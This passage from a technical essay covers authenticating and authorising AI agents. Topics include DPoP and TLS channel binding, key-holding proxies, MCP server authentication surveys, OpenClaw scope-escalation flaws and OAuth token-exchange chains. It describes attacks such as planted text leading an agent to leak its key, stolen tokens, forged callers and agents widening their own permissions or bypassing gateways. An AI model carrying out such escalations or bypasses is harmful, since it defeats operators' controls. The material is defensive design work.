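3. The broker checks that the key in the token made the signature and that the proof fits the request.

The broker can also give deployer a fresh random value to include in its proofs. This stops someone with brief access to the key from signing proofs in advance and using them later.

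A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which is a weakness when an agent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In the sample request for MCP's July 2026 revision, the client sends a POST to `/mcp` and names the tool in the body and a header. Calls to `read_ticket` and `release_software` on one server would therefore have the same method and address. If reader found a fresh proof in deployer's log, it could attach the proof and token to a different call.

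The broker can refuse a proof whose random ID it has already seen, but this works only if the original request arrived. In the log example, deployer's request timed out and may never have reached the broker. The harness should therefore keep both tokens and proofs out of its logs.

### Tying a token to one connection

Channel binding ties a credential to a single encrypted connection. It was designed partly to stop relays.

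Suppose a broker identifies callers by asking them to sign a random number. Reader connects to the broker and receives a number. It then poses as a service that deployer uses and asks deployer to sign the same number. Reader returns the signature, and the broker mistakes reader for deployer. This attack fails if deployer also signs a value unique to its current connection. The signature then covers the value for deployer's connection to reader, and the broker rejects it because the broker's connection to reader has a different value.

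Whited (2022), in *Channel Bindings for TLS 1.3*, defines such a value. The document is an internet standard, RFC 9266. Both ends of a connection calculate the value from secrets they already share, using the exporter function built into TLS:

$$\mathrm{cb} = \text{TLS-Exporter}(\texttt{"EXPORTER-Channel-Binding"},\ \texttt{""},\ 32)$$

The label separates this value from others that programs derive from the same connection. The second input, the context, is empty, and the result is 32 bytes long. In TLS 1.3, the function has two steps:

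$$k = \text{Derive-Secret}(S,\ \text{label},\ \texttt{""})$$

$$\mathrm{cb} = \text{HKDF-Expand-Label}(k,\ \texttt{"exporter"},\ H(\text{context}),\ 32)$$

S is a secret that both ends derive from the keys they agreed on and the opening messages they exchanged, and H is a hash function. The keys and messages contain fresh random values, so a new connection has a different S and, in practice, a different cb. Nobody can reverse either step to recover S.

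Suppose the issuer has put the hash of cb for deployer's connection in deployer's token. Reader copies the token and sends it over another connection. The broker calculates cb from its own end of that connection, finds that its hash doesn't match the one in the token, and refuses the request. Learning deployer's cb doesn't help reader, because the broker never takes cb from the request. Whited therefore treats cb as public and forbids using it as a secret key.

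The issuer must get the value from a component it trusts. If reader could request a token containing deployer's name and the value from reader's own connection, the broker would accept that token.

With this protection, Deployer needs a new token every time it reconnects. And if a load balancer ends the TLS connection, the broker behind it can't calculate cb. People are likely to deploy the new version of MCP this way, since it was designed so that a load balancer can send any request to any copy of a server.

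Two agents that share a connection also share cb, so it can't distinguish them. Whited allows an application to use the value for only one authentication per connection and requires it to close the connection afterwards.

| Token | What it is tied to | What a thief needs besides the token |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | Nothing | Nothing |
| Certificate-bound token (RFC 8705) | The caller's certificate | The certificate's private key |
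| DPoP token (RFC 9449) | The caller's public key | The private key, or a fresh unused proof |
| Token containing an exporter value (RFC 9266) | One TLS connection | Access to that connection |

### Where to keep the key

If deployer's private key is in a file that its sandbox can read, planted text could lead deployer's model to run code that sends the key to an attacker. The attacker could then complete a mutual TLS handshake or sign DPoP proofs as deployer. A token tied to deployer's old connection would still fail for the attacker, who might however use the key to request a token for a new connection.

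A security chip can prevent copying. Another option is a proxy outside the sandbox that holds the key and attaches the credential:

1. The launcher gives deployer's sandbox a labelled socket to the proxy and no other way out.
2. Deployer sends a request without a credential.
3. The proxy removes any credential that deployer wrote into the request itself.
4. The proxy looks up the credential for deployer and the requested destination. If there isn't one, it refuses the request.
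5. The proxy connects to the broker, adds the credential and signs whatever the broker requires.
6. The proxy returns the broker's response to deployer.

In step 4, the proxy has to check the destination as well as the agent, or deployer could have it send the credential to an attacker's address. The response can also leak a credential if the broker repeats the request's headers in an error message.

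When Amazon, Google or a customer's authorization server exchanges a Claude Tag agent's token for one of its own credentials, Anthropic's Agent Proxy holds the new credential and never gives it to Claude's sandbox.

Code in the deployer's sandbox can still misuse the credential by sending requests through the proxy. But the misuse stops when the operator closes the socket, whereas a copied key works from anywhere until it expires or the operator revokes it.

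The TLS connection now ends at the proxy, so cb identifies the proxy's connection, not deployer's. If the proxy also carries reader's requests, it should open a separate connection to the broker for each agent.

### Grimlock

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grimlock*, propose a system that combines proxies with channel binding. They work at Roblox, which runs an online games platform. Each agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host can't read, and each host has a proxy called a guard in another such machine. When an agent on one host contacts an agent on another, Grimlock works like this:

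1. The sending agent opens an ordinary network connection.
2. A small program in the kernel redirects the connection to the local guard. The kernel feature that allows this is called eBPF, and the agent's code doesn't need to change.
3. The guard records which sandbox the connection came from, where it is going and a hash of the scope that the agent has requested.
4. The guard opens a TLS 1.3 connection to the guard on the other host. On first contact, the guards authenticate each other.
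5. Before sending any of the agent's data, both guards calculate an exporter value. Unlike Whited's version, the context isn't empty and includes a fresh random value, the intended recipient and the requested scope.
6. The receiving side returns attestation, which here means hardware-backed evidence of the software it is running. The evidence includes a hash of the exporter value.
7. A verifier checks the evidence against the operator's policy and issues a short-lived scope token tied to the connection.
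8. The receiving guard checks the attestation result and the token's scope, recipient, expiry and connection. Only then does it pass the decrypted data to the receiving agent.

If someone copies the scope token to another connection, the exporter value won't match. Including the hash in the attestation also stops an attacker from reusing valid evidence from a different machine or an earlier connection.

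The receiving guard still can't detect which sandbox sent the request. It relies on the sending guard's record from step 3, so a compromised sending guard could presumably pass off reader's request as deployer's. The evidence in step 6 also comes from the receiving side. Identifying the sender therefore depends on the guards' mutual authentication and the verifier's decision to issue the token.

The paper is short and reports no measurements. Wu and colleagues call the encryption efficient because the kernel performs it, but they give no timings. They also don't report testing whether an agent can get around the guard. Grimlock is a plausible design, but its security and speed haven't been shown.

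### A draft rule for accepting an agent

A valid token can be used on the right connection for the wrong request. For example, Deployer might use a token for releasing one package to release another. *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization* (Okutomi, 2026) calls this kind of error context diversion. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the IETF. No IETF working group is listed as its sponsor, and the July 2026 version expires on 31 January 2027. Okutomi is seeking Informational status, so the document wouldn't become an internet standard even if it were published.

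Okutomi separates permission from proof of presence. A grant, signed by an authority the broker trusts, describes what deployer may do. A session proof, signed with deployer's key, shows that deployer is using that grant on this connection. The broker needs both, and both must be consistent with its own policy for the request.

To connect them, both sides calculate an exporter value whose context includes:

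- a hash of the grant
- the service that should accept it
- the task and the target, such as a particular release and the billing package
- a random value chosen by the broker for one use
- the kind of interaction and each side's role in it

Each field comes with its length, so a caller can't write a value that the broker would read as the start of the next field. The session proof contains hashes of the context and of the exporter value, and the broker compares them with its own.

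The exporter value won't match if reader copies the grant and proof to another connection, and the context won't match if someone tries to reuse them on deployer's connection for a different package. These checks close the gap that DPoP leaves in MCP, as long as the broker builds the task and target from the actual request.

Okutomi also identifies a case that none of this solves. Suppose a deployer starts a subagent and creates its private key. If the deployer keeps a copy, it can sign as the subagent. To rule this out, the broker needs attestation that the key is protected from whoever created the subagent. Without that attestation, the draft doesn't let the broker claim that the two are isolated from each other.

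The draft leaves the message format and several other details to separate specifications, so two programs that follow it may not work together. Its main method requires the broker to calculate the exporter value itself, so a deployment where a load balancer terminates TLS needs a different arrangement.

### How remote MCP servers authenticate callers

Many deployed servers haven't reached the point where copying a token is the main problem. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible servers. They sent each one an MCP greeting and confirmed 7,973 live servers:

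| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Most of the unauthenticated servers they examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 internal customer records. The search engines can't reach servers on private networks, so these shares describe only publicly visible servers.

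The rest of the study is about OAuth, in which a program registers a callback address with an authorization server. The user approves the program in a browser, the server sends a one-time code to the callback address, and the program exchanges the code for a token. A protection called PKCE requires whoever exchanges the code to know a secret chosen at the start of the login.

Zhou and colleagues could fully test 119 servers, about 5% of those that used OAuth. All 119 allowed programs to register automatically, because the researchers had selected servers with that feature. Every one had at least one of nine types of flaw:

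| Flaw | Servers affected |
|---|---|
| Lets anonymous programs register any callback address | 114 |
| Lets a program omit or weaken PKCE | 81 |
| Doesn't show the user where the code will go | 72 |
| Accepts a callback address that doesn't match the registered one | 28 |
| Accepts a program ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Uses PKCE for its own login but not for the linked service's | 12 |
| Accepts a changed callback address hidden in another field | 7 |
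| Lets someone use a code more than once | 6 |
| Omits or poorly randomises the value that protects against forged logins | 3 |

The researchers checked the flaws by hand and obtained nine entries in the public vulnerability database. The counts above add up to 335, although the paper gives a total of 325. The flaws are widespread in this sample either way, but the sample is too selective to show how common they are across all MCP servers.

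The most common flaw lets an attacker register a program with their own callback address. The attacker then sends a victim a link to approve the program. If the victim approves, the server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token to the victim's account.

Tying the token to a key or connection wouldn't prevent this attack, because the attacker requests the token and the issuer would tie it to the attacker's key or connection. PKCE doesn't help either, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret. The authorization server has to restrict callback addresses and show the user where the authorization code will go.

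The Model Context Protocol specification deprecated automatic registration in July 2026. The replacement identifies a program by a document its developer publishes on the web. Existing servers can keep automatic registration for compatibility, and those that do will still have the flaw. The new method requires the authorization server to fetch a web address supplied by an unknown program, and the specification warns that an attacker could use this to reach private systems.

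### MCP session identifiers

Before July 2026, an MCP server could give a client a session ID, which the client sent back in a header with each later request. A server that treated this ID as proof of identity would have made it a bearer token. The rules forbade this, as *MCP Phantom Task Injection* by felixbillieres notes, but only recommended that session IDs be hard to guess. He describes an attack that combines sessions with two other MCP features to collect a user's credentials, and rates its severity at 8.1 out of 10.

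The July revision of the Model Context Protocol removed session IDs. Servers that need to remember something between requests now use handles, such as shopping basket numbers. The protocol forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication.

A handle may be easier to steal than the old session ID because it appears in the model's context. It can end up in conversation histories and summaries, and planted text could cause the model to reveal it. MCP's remedy is to store each handle with the user ID from a verified token, and to refuse the handle if anyone else presents it.

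This protects users from each other, but it doesn't necessarily protect agents from each other. If reader and deployer both act for the same person and their tokens name only that person, reader could use a handle that the server created for deployer. To prevent this, the server would also need to store the agent's identity with the handle. If the server takes that identity from a bearer token, anyone who steals both the token and the handle can use them.

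## How permissions are kept out of the caller's reach

If a broker takes reader's permissions from the request, reader can get the broker to release the billing package without posing as deployer, even when the broker has identified reader correctly.

### From identity to permission

To prevent this, the broker should handle each request in this order:

1. It takes the caller's identity from the connection.
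2. It looks up the scopes that the operator has granted to that caller, in a table the caller can't change.
3. If the request lists scopes, the broker keeps only those that are also in the table.
4. It works out which scope the action needs, and refuses the action if that scope isn't among those left.
5. It repeats the lookup for the next request, or discards stored results whenever the operator changes the table.

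In Python, using the earlier `identify` function:

```python
GRANTS = {"reader": {"read_tickets"},
          "deployer": {"read_tickets", "release_software"}}

def handle(conn, request):
    held = GRANTS.get(identify(conn), set())
    asked = set(request.get("scopes", held))
    if needed_scope(request) not in held & asked:
        raise PermissionError
    run(request)
```

Write G(a) for the scopes granted to caller a, and R(m) for the scopes listed in message m. The scopes in effect are

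$$E = G(\mathrm{id}(c)) \cap R(m)$$

E can't include anything outside G(id(c)), whatever m contains, so the caller can give up scopes by leaving them off the list but can't gain any. If reader asks for administrator rights, the intersection is empty and the broker refuses the release.

A broker could ignore the requested list, but honouring it lets a harness request fewer permissions than the agent is allowed. In this example, deployer may also read tickets. While the model summarises tickets, deployer's harness can request only `read_tickets`, so that an instruction planted in a ticket can't trigger a release.

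### Scopes that OpenClaw's callers gave themselves

OpenClaw, the framework behind the agents that accepted a false owner on Discord, has several times made the mistake of trusting the scopes, or permissions, that a client declares for itself. Its central service, the Gateway, takes requests from a browser dashboard called the Control UI, from command-line tools and from helper programs. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* lists the scopes these clients can have, including `operator.read`, `operator.write` and `operator.admin`, which covers all the others. An agent that can run code and has obtained a credential could also connect as a client.

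In CVE-2026-22172, the client had to present a valid shared token or password, and it declared the scopes it wanted. Clients normally identify their device with a signing key, which someone approves in a step called pairing. For certain helper programs without a device identity, the Gateway kept the declared scopes without checking them against its own records. A client could therefore declare `operator.admin` and perform operations reserved for administrators, according to GCVE's *GHSA-RQPP-RJJ8-7WV8* (2026).

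The authentication worked, since the client knew the secret. But as in the ServiceNow flaw, a separate claim determined the client's privileges. Version 2026.3.12 clears claimed scopes unless the server has a basis for them, and its developers added tests for this kind of connection.

OSV's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026) rates the severity at 9.4 out of 10, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026) rates it at 9.9 on an older scale. Both ratings are based on the assumption that the shared secret was supposed to give limited access. OpenClaw's current documentation calls anyone with the secret a trusted operator, and some of its HTTP interfaces grant that person the full default scopes even if they request fewer. An operator who wants to restrict reader shouldn't give it the shared secret, even on a fixed version.

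### Why a stored value is no safer than its source

CVE-2026-53821 affected another way of connecting, trusted-proxy mode, in which a proxy logs users in and passes their names to the Gateway. A user with restricted access could open a Control UI connection from a new, unapproved device and declare `operator.admin`. The Gateway stored that scope with the connection before checking whether anyone had approved it.

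The scopes arrived in a header on the request that opened the connection, according to *CVE-2026-53821* by the security company SecureLayer7. *OpenClaw*, security vendor Corgea's copy of the advisory, says the administrator rights then lasted until the connection closed or the Gateway validated it again. OSV's *CVE-2026-53821* (2026) rates the severity at 8.7 and lists 2026.5.18 as the fixed version.

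The Gateway stored the scopes that the client requested in its opening message, m₀, and checked each later request against them, so the client didn't need to claim anything after the connection opened. This resembles checking a label, except that a launcher writes a label before the agent runs any code, and these scopes came from the client itself. The Gateway stored R(m₀) when it should have stored G(id(c)) ∩ R(m₀), which keeps only the requested scopes that were also granted to the client's identity.

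The code that checks later requests can't tell the two apart, because both are just a list of scopes attached to a connection. The difference is in the line that stores them:

```python
conn.scopes = set(opening["scopes"])                  # unsafe
conn.scopes = GRANTS[caller] & set(opening["scopes"])  # safe
```

Programmers can make the mistake less likely by keeping requested and granted scopes in separate fields and letting only the lookup write to the granted field.

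OpenClaw's developers fixed at least two other flaws of this kind. Before version 2026.2.25, a client with the shared secret could attach an unapproved device and assign itself scopes (OSV, *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j*, 2026). Version 2026.3.22 fixed a case in which Control UI sessions behind a trusted proxy kept declared scopes despite having no device identity (GitLab, *GHSA-48vw-m3qc-wr99*, 2026). In a related flaw, the Gateway skipped pairing for a connection that gave its client name as `control-ui`, which exposed some Gateway functions to unpaired machines (GitLab, *CVE-2026-32057*, 2026).

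These flaws affected different combinations of login method and device identity. Each combination probably had its own code for deciding which scopes to keep, so fixing one left the others exposed. A broker with several ways to connect should use the same permission lookup for all of them.

### How OpenClaw now calculates scopes

For a Control UI connection through a trusted proxy, the Gateway now combines four sets:

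$$E = (D \cup I) \cap H \cap L$$

D contains the scopes approved for the device, and I contains any scopes the operator has granted to the user whose name the proxy verified. H is an optional limit that the proxy sends in a header, and L is the limit for the user's role. A session without a device identity adds no scopes to D, whatever scopes it declares. The header that SecureLayer7 blames for the earlier flaw can now only reduce the scopes on these connections.

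H imposes no limit if the header is missing, but an empty header gives the session no scopes. L applies only if the operator has configured roles. For a hardened installation, OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* recommends a default role that denies everything.

Some scopes include others, so OpenClaw expands both the user's scopes and the role's scopes before intersecting them. For example, write access includes read access, so a user who holds only `operator.write` and whose role allows only `operator.read` keeps `operator.read`. Without the expansion, the two names wouldn't match and the user would be left with no scopes.

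OpenClaw has also had the opposite flaw, granting a client more access than it requested. OSV's *GHSA-4f8g-77mw-3rxc* (2026) describes plugin requests that declared read access and received write access. Version 2026.4.8 fixed this. The severity was only 2.0, but the flaw would have restored write access to a harness that had deliberately given it up.

Ordinary HTTP requests in trusted-proxy mode follow different rules. OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth* states that the Gateway honours the scopes in the header and gives requests without the header a default set that includes `operator.admin`. If the operator has configured roles, they still limit these requests. Without roles, an operator who has restricted someone's Control UI access may still leave that person with administrator rights over HTTP.

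### Checking the action, not just the method

Once the broker has the caller's scopes, it still has to decide which one a request needs. The method's name may not be enough, because the same method can do harmless or dangerous things depending on its arguments. OpenClaw therefore derives the required scope from the arguments as well:

| Request | Scope needed |
|---|---|
| Delete a session that is already archived | `operator.write` |
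| Delete any other session | `operator.admin` |
| Read the voice configuration | `operator.read` |
| Read it with its secrets included | `operator.read` and `operator.talk.secrets` |
| Send a chat message | `operator.write` |
| Send a chat message containing a command to change the configuration | `operator.write` and `operator.admin` |

The last row matters most for agents. If the Gateway checked only for permission to send messages, a client could change the configuration by typing the command into a chat. OpenClaw also refuses any method that its developers haven't assigned a scope, so a forgotten method fails with an error instead of being open to everyone.

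Even with these checks, OpenClaw's documentation describes scopes as a guardrail within one trusted group and doesn't claim that they can separate callers who distrust each other. Write access covers tool use across the whole Gateway. Where stronger isolation is necessary, the documentation recommends running separate Gateways under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines, so isolating reader from deployer this way would require two Gateways.

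### Caching and revocation

If the broker looks up permissions for every request, a change applies to the next request. When the permissions table is on another server, each lookup adds a delay, so the broker may store the result. If it stores the result for ten minutes, a caller can keep a revoked permission for up to ten minutes. If it stores the result until the connection closes, the caller may keep the permission indefinitely by holding the connection open.

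The broker can avoid applying outdated permissions by discarding stored ones when the table changes. When an administrator changes someone's role, OpenClaw closes that person's active connections, and the new limit applies when they reconnect. If the operator has enabled live configuration reloading, edits to the role settings take effect without a restart. According to Corgea's copy of the advisory for CVE-2026-53821, operators running affected versions should restart the Gateway after changing the proxy's authorization policy.

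OpenClaw warns operators not to rely on removing a user from the proxy's allowed list to cut off their access, because an approved device may have a credential that works without the proxy. When roles are in use, the Gateway doesn't issue reusable device tokens to people who log in through a proxy. These tokens aren't tied to a person, so someone could use one to get around their role's limit.

Permissions can also change while a request is waiting. Suppose a user asks for administrator rights, an administrator demotes the user, and someone else then approves the old request. OpenClaw checks the user's role again after the approval and before it returns the new token, so the approval has no effect.

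If the operator revokes deployer's access after discovering a planted instruction, the revocation should also stop any release that deployer has already queued. OpenClaw cancels work that depended on a revoked grant, and restoring the grant doesn't bring it back. This is sensible because an operator who restores access after cleaning up the agent might otherwise let the harmful release run without knowing it was still queued.

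### A survey of MCP servers

OpenClaw's flaws came from trusting a caller's list of permissions. A server can also give all callers the same permissions because it never tells one caller from another. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. For example, a server might log in to Slack with a powerful credential when it starts and then use that credential for anyone who calls its tools.

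They collected the code of 6,137 MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and built a program to analyse it:

1. The program finds the places where a tool call starts running the server's code.
2. It follows the code from there to sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file, and looks for an authorization check along the way.
3. If it finds authorization code but can't tell whether the check applies to every call, it runs the server and tests whether a call succeeds.

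Huang and colleagues measured the program's accuracy by checking 100 projects by hand. In the Python projects, it found 94% of the tools and 92.3% of the authorization code, with a false positive rate of 4.2%. In the JavaScript and TypeScript projects, it found all of the tools and 90.1% of the authorization code, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. Missing a real check could make a safe server look unsafe, while a false positive could make an unsafe server look safe. They report no accuracy figure for the final verdict on whether a server ties permission to the caller.

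The program sorted insecure servers into three patterns. Adding up the categories in the results gives these totals:

| Pattern | What the server does | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| AuthNone | Makes no authorization check | 1,279 |
| AuthCache | Checks once, saves the result and reuses it for later calls | 242 |
| AuthRuntime | Checks while running, but relies on shared state in memory or on incomplete checks | 1,639 |

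The counts add up to 3,160, but Huang and colleagues classify only 2,846 servers as insecure, so some servers must fit more than one pattern, presumably because they offer several tools.

Huang and colleagues report that 46.4% of servers are insecure, which is 2,846 divided by all 6,137. But their results list only 2,554 secure servers, so the program seems to have rated about 5,400. The percentages in the same results also imply a total of 5,400. Among rated servers, the insecure share is

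$$\frac{2846}{2846 + 2554} \approx 52.7\%$$

They don't explain what happened to the other 737 servers. If the program's ratings are correct, the insecure share of all 6,137 is between 46.4% (if every unrated server is secure) and 58.4% (if none is).

Popular projects did no better. Only 23 of the 66 rated servers with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub were secure.

These figures don't show how many servers an attacker could exploit. Huang and colleagues assume that a legitimate user has already authorized the server and that the attacker can send it requests. Many MCP servers are connected only to their harness, through a private pipe, so they may be safe from outsiders even without an authorization check. The tests in step 3 connect to every server through a proxy, including those that normally use a pipe. A successful call therefore shows that the server's code didn't block it, but not that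 an outsider could have made it.

Huang and colleagues found better evidence of real danger in a smaller check of 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars. Eight had authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server. Two of these already had public vulnerability entries, a third had a fix in its latest release, and disclosure was under way for the other five.

The paper's sample repair separates callers by creating a session for each connection. But it decides whether to create a session by comparing a stored client ID with a name the client supplies, so a caller that learns the expected name can pass the check. The repair also relies on an opening message to establish who is calling, which MCP's July 2026 revision no longer allows.

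### Signing the user's message in aiAuthZ

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, proposes a gateway that keeps the permission table on a separate host, for which the agent has no credentials. It identifies the person who gave the agent its instructions, using a secret key that the person shares with the gateway. If user u sends a message in session s, the user's software calculates

$$\sigma = \mathrm{HMAC}_{k_u}(u,\ s,\ \text{SHA-256}(\text{message}),\ n,\ t)$$

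HMAC is a function that produces a short code from a key and some data. Here k<sub>u</sub> is the user's key, n is a random value for one use and t is the time. The gateway then works as follows:

1. It checks the code, rejects a message more than five minutes old, and rejects any random value it has seen before.
2. It ties the session to the user who sent its first verified message, and records the latest message as the active one.
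3. When the agent calls a tool, its harness sends the session number and the active message's number.
4. The gateway finds the user who signed that message and looks up their role.
5. It checks whether the role may use the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable and whether the tool has reached its rate limit.

If a guest writes "the owner has approved this", their signature still identifies them as the guest, so the gateway applies the guest's permissions even if the model treats the claim as true.

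Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from the *Agents of Chaos* study by Shapira and colleagues. He ran each attack five times and counted a failure if the model made the dangerous call at least once. Of the 14 models that completed all eight attacks, the worst refused 38% and the best refused all. The gateway blocked every dangerous call. Kodathala acknowledges that a policy that denies those tools to guests will always do this. The test shows that the gateway's blocking doesn't depend on the model, but it doesn't measure the benefit of signed messages.

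A comparison on nine cases from the same study tests the value of checking identity more directly. The full system blocked all nine, while a version that checked tool arguments without identifying the user blocked four. The other five involved an impostor using a tool that the owner also needed. Without identifying the user, the gateway could only allow the tool for both or deny it to both. Kodathala wrote the simpler version himself to resemble a rival system, so the result supports checking identity but doesn't show which of the two products is better.

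He also ran simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for planted instructions. The gateway used a list of approved payees to block all seven calls that would have helped the attacker. Signatures played no part, because the planted instructions ran under the real user's identity. The list also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models.

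The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide. This appears to exclude the time a request takes to reach the other host, which would probably be much longer.

A signature shows which person wrote a message, and it remains valid even if the message passes through several programs. A connection shows which program sent a request, but several people may be using that program.

aiAuthZ signs the user's message, not the tool call that follows. If deployer's owner signs "summarise today's tickets" and a ticket persuades deployer to release the billing package, the release carries the number of a genuine message from the owner. The gateway can stop it only if the owner's own permissions or the limits on arguments forbid it. A compromised harness that serves both an owner and a guest could probably also attach the owner's message number to something the guest requested. Giving each user's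 agent a separate, labelled connection would help prevent this.

The gateway can block only the calls that pass through it. In Kodathala's tests with two agent frameworks, a model that still had the framework's built-in command, file and web tools used them instead of the gateway. He recommends disabling the duplicate tools, restricting the agent's network so that it can connect only through the gateway, and keeping passwords on the gateway.

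### Who may register agents and change the rules

The permission lookup is useless if the agent being checked can edit the table. Some coding agents have been able to edit the settings files that control which actions they can take without asking for approval. A broker's table should therefore be outside every agent's sandbox, in a file or database that only the operator's account can change. aiAuthZ goes further by keeping the table on another host, so even an agent that takes over its own machine can't change the table unless it also obtains credentials for that host.

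An agent may also be able to change the table through a permission that seems unrelated. For example, deployer has permission to release software. If the operator distributes the table as part of a software package, deployer could release a new version that gives deployer more rights. The operator therefore has to exclude the broker, its configuration and the launcher from whatever deployer may release.

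Registration needs similar protection, because whoever registers an agent determines what it can do. Open registration like Thrum's is acceptable only if a new agent starts with few permissions and can't take over an existing agent's name.

OpenClaw lets people without administrator rights approve devices, but limits what they can grant. If a is the approver and S is the set of scopes requested for an ordinary client, the approval succeeds only if

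$$S \subseteq E(a)$$

where E(a) contains the scopes that a already has, including those that broader scopes imply. A chain of approvals therefore can't produce a scope that the first approver lacked. For a machine that will run commands on the Gateway's behalf, the approver needs more than the right to approve devices. Ordinary commands also require `operator.write`, and running programs on the machine requires `operator.admin`. Only an administrator can assign roles or change the configuration.

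This rule doesn't stop an approver from approving a second device with the same scopes as its own. If reader could do this, it might keep using the second device after the operator revoked the first. OpenClaw reduces this risk by letting a client that logs in with a device token manage only its own device entry, unless the client has administrator rights.

Operators can weaken these protections for convenience. In trusted-proxy mode, OpenClaw can approve new devices automatically, although this is off by default. If the operator adds `operator.admin` to the scopes that OpenClaw may grant this way, anyone who can log in through the proxy can obtain administrator rights, and a device that requests no scopes receives those rights automatically. OpenClaw's security audit reports this setting as critical.

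## Identity across gateways and chains of agents

A connection identifies only the program at its other end. If that program is passing on someone else's request, the connection still identifies the program correctly, but not who originally made the request.

Suppose Jane asks a planning agent to summarise her open support tickets. The planning agent gives the search to a research agent, which sends a query to a gateway. The gateway, a broker that forwards only the requests it allows, passes the query to the ticket database.

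| Receiver | Sender its connection identifies | Senders it knows only from claims |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Jane | None |
| Research agent | Planner | Jane |
| Gateway | Research agent | Jane, planner |
| Database | Gateway | Jane, planner, research agent |

The database's connection would look the same if the gateway had made up all three earlier names, so each of them needs separate proof.

Agent Assembly's *Agent-to-Agent Identity (Zero-trust A2A)* describes a gateway that doesn't verify the identity of the calling agent. When agent A calls a tool that agent B runs, the request to the gateway contains both agents' names but only B's credential. B puts A's name in the `caller_agent_id` field, which the documentation describes as B's attestation, not a credential. A compromised B could therefore name any other agent as the caller, and the audit log would record that name.

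### Gateways that write the identity header

The gateway knows from its own connection that the research agent is calling. It can pass this on in a header, as long as it first deletes any identity header that the agent wrote:

```python
def forward(conn, request):
    headers = {name: value for name, value in request.headers.items()
               if not name.lower().startswith("x-remote-")}
    headers["X-Remote-User"] = identify(conn)
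    return send_to_database(headers, request.body)
```

kcp's *authheaders* (2026) documents this method for kcp, a Kubernetes-based project whose proxies forward requests to several back-end servers. The servers believe the headers without further checks, so the proxy must always remove the client's copies first.

The method fails if the research agent can reach the database directly. The agent can then send `X-Remote-User: administrator` itself, and a database that trusts the header will treat it as the administrator. As in OpenClaw's trusted-proxy flaw, the client writes the header that determines its own privileges.

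The database therefore has to check that the connection comes from the gateway. The documentation for OKD, a version of Kubernetes, tells operators to block `X-Remote-User` in client requests and to require a certificate from the proxy. The database also has to distinguish the gateway's certificate from everyone else's. If one authority issues certificates to both the gateway and the agents, and the database accepts any of these certificates as the gateway's, the research agent can use its own certificate to pose as the gateway. The Kubernetes documentation warns against identifying a proxy through a certificate authority that also serves another purpose.

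The operator should also close the direct route. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes network rules that let an agent on Kubernetes reach only the gateway, the model and the service that looks up network addresses. If an agent gets around the gateway with a stolen token, the Kubernetes server itself still blocks certain actions by agents, such as deleting a program or scaling it to zero copies. The paper reports no measurements, so the design is untested.

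### A new token at each step

The header identifies the research agent but not Jane or the planner. To cover the whole chain, an authorization server can issue a new token at each step, using a method that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out as internet standard RFC 8693. Jane's request could work like this:

1. Jane logs in, and the planner receives a token with her as the subject.
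2. The planner sends the authorization server Jane's token as the `subject_token` and its own as the `actor_token`. The server checks both and issues a token with Jane as the subject and the planner as the actor.
3. The research agent receives this token from the planner and sends it to the gateway, along with its own.
4. The gateway exchanges the two for a token that the database will accept.

The final token's payload might be:

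```json
{
  "iss": "example-issuer",
  "aud": "ticket-database",
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "sub": "jane",
  "scope": "read_tickets",
  "act": {
    "sub": "research-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planner" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` names the current actor, and the inner one names an earlier actor. The standard allows the database to base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's top-level claims, such as its subject and scope. Earlier actors are listed only for information. The database can therefore refuse a query because the research agent lacks permission, but not because the planner lacks it. If the gateway named itself as the actor in step 4, the research agent would become an earlier actor, and the database could no longer consider the research agent's permissions.

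This token expresses delegation because it identifies Jane and the agent acting for her separately. If the gateway left out the `actor_token` in step 4, the server couldn't create a delegation token. The agent would instead receive an impersonation token, which identifies only Jane, and the database would treat the query as Jane's own and log it under her name.

A token can include a `may_act` field naming a party allowed to act for its subject. The authorization server should authenticate whoever requests an exchange, because otherwise a thief could trade one stolen token for others. Revoking Jane's original token doesn't normally cancel the tokens already issued from it, so these should expire quickly.

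*Agent Identity in Tokens* describes an early-access version from Auth0, which sells login services. This version limits a chain to five hops and supports these exchanges only when the subject is a user, so it doesn't support chains that an agent starts on its own. Its tokens can be tied to a private key, but a delegation token that isn't tied to one is an ordinary bearer token.

### Whether to believe the earlier names

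The authorization server signs the whole token, so an agent can't edit the chain, but the signature doesn't prove that every step happened. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up sent to the standard's mailing list, points out that the steps aren't individually protected. Someone with two or more genuine tokens could combine them into a chain that never occurred. For example, a compromised agent might submit Jane's token from one task with another agent's token from a different task. Both are valid, and the standard doesn't require the server to check that they belong together. A strict `may_act` rule would block some combinations, but not those where the other agent is allowed to act for Jane.

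*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that `act` doesn't record the limits set at each step and that the delegating agent never confirms the entry. It proposes a new field for the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each agent sign a proof of its own step. The proof includes the chain so far and the next recipient. Both documents are individual drafts.

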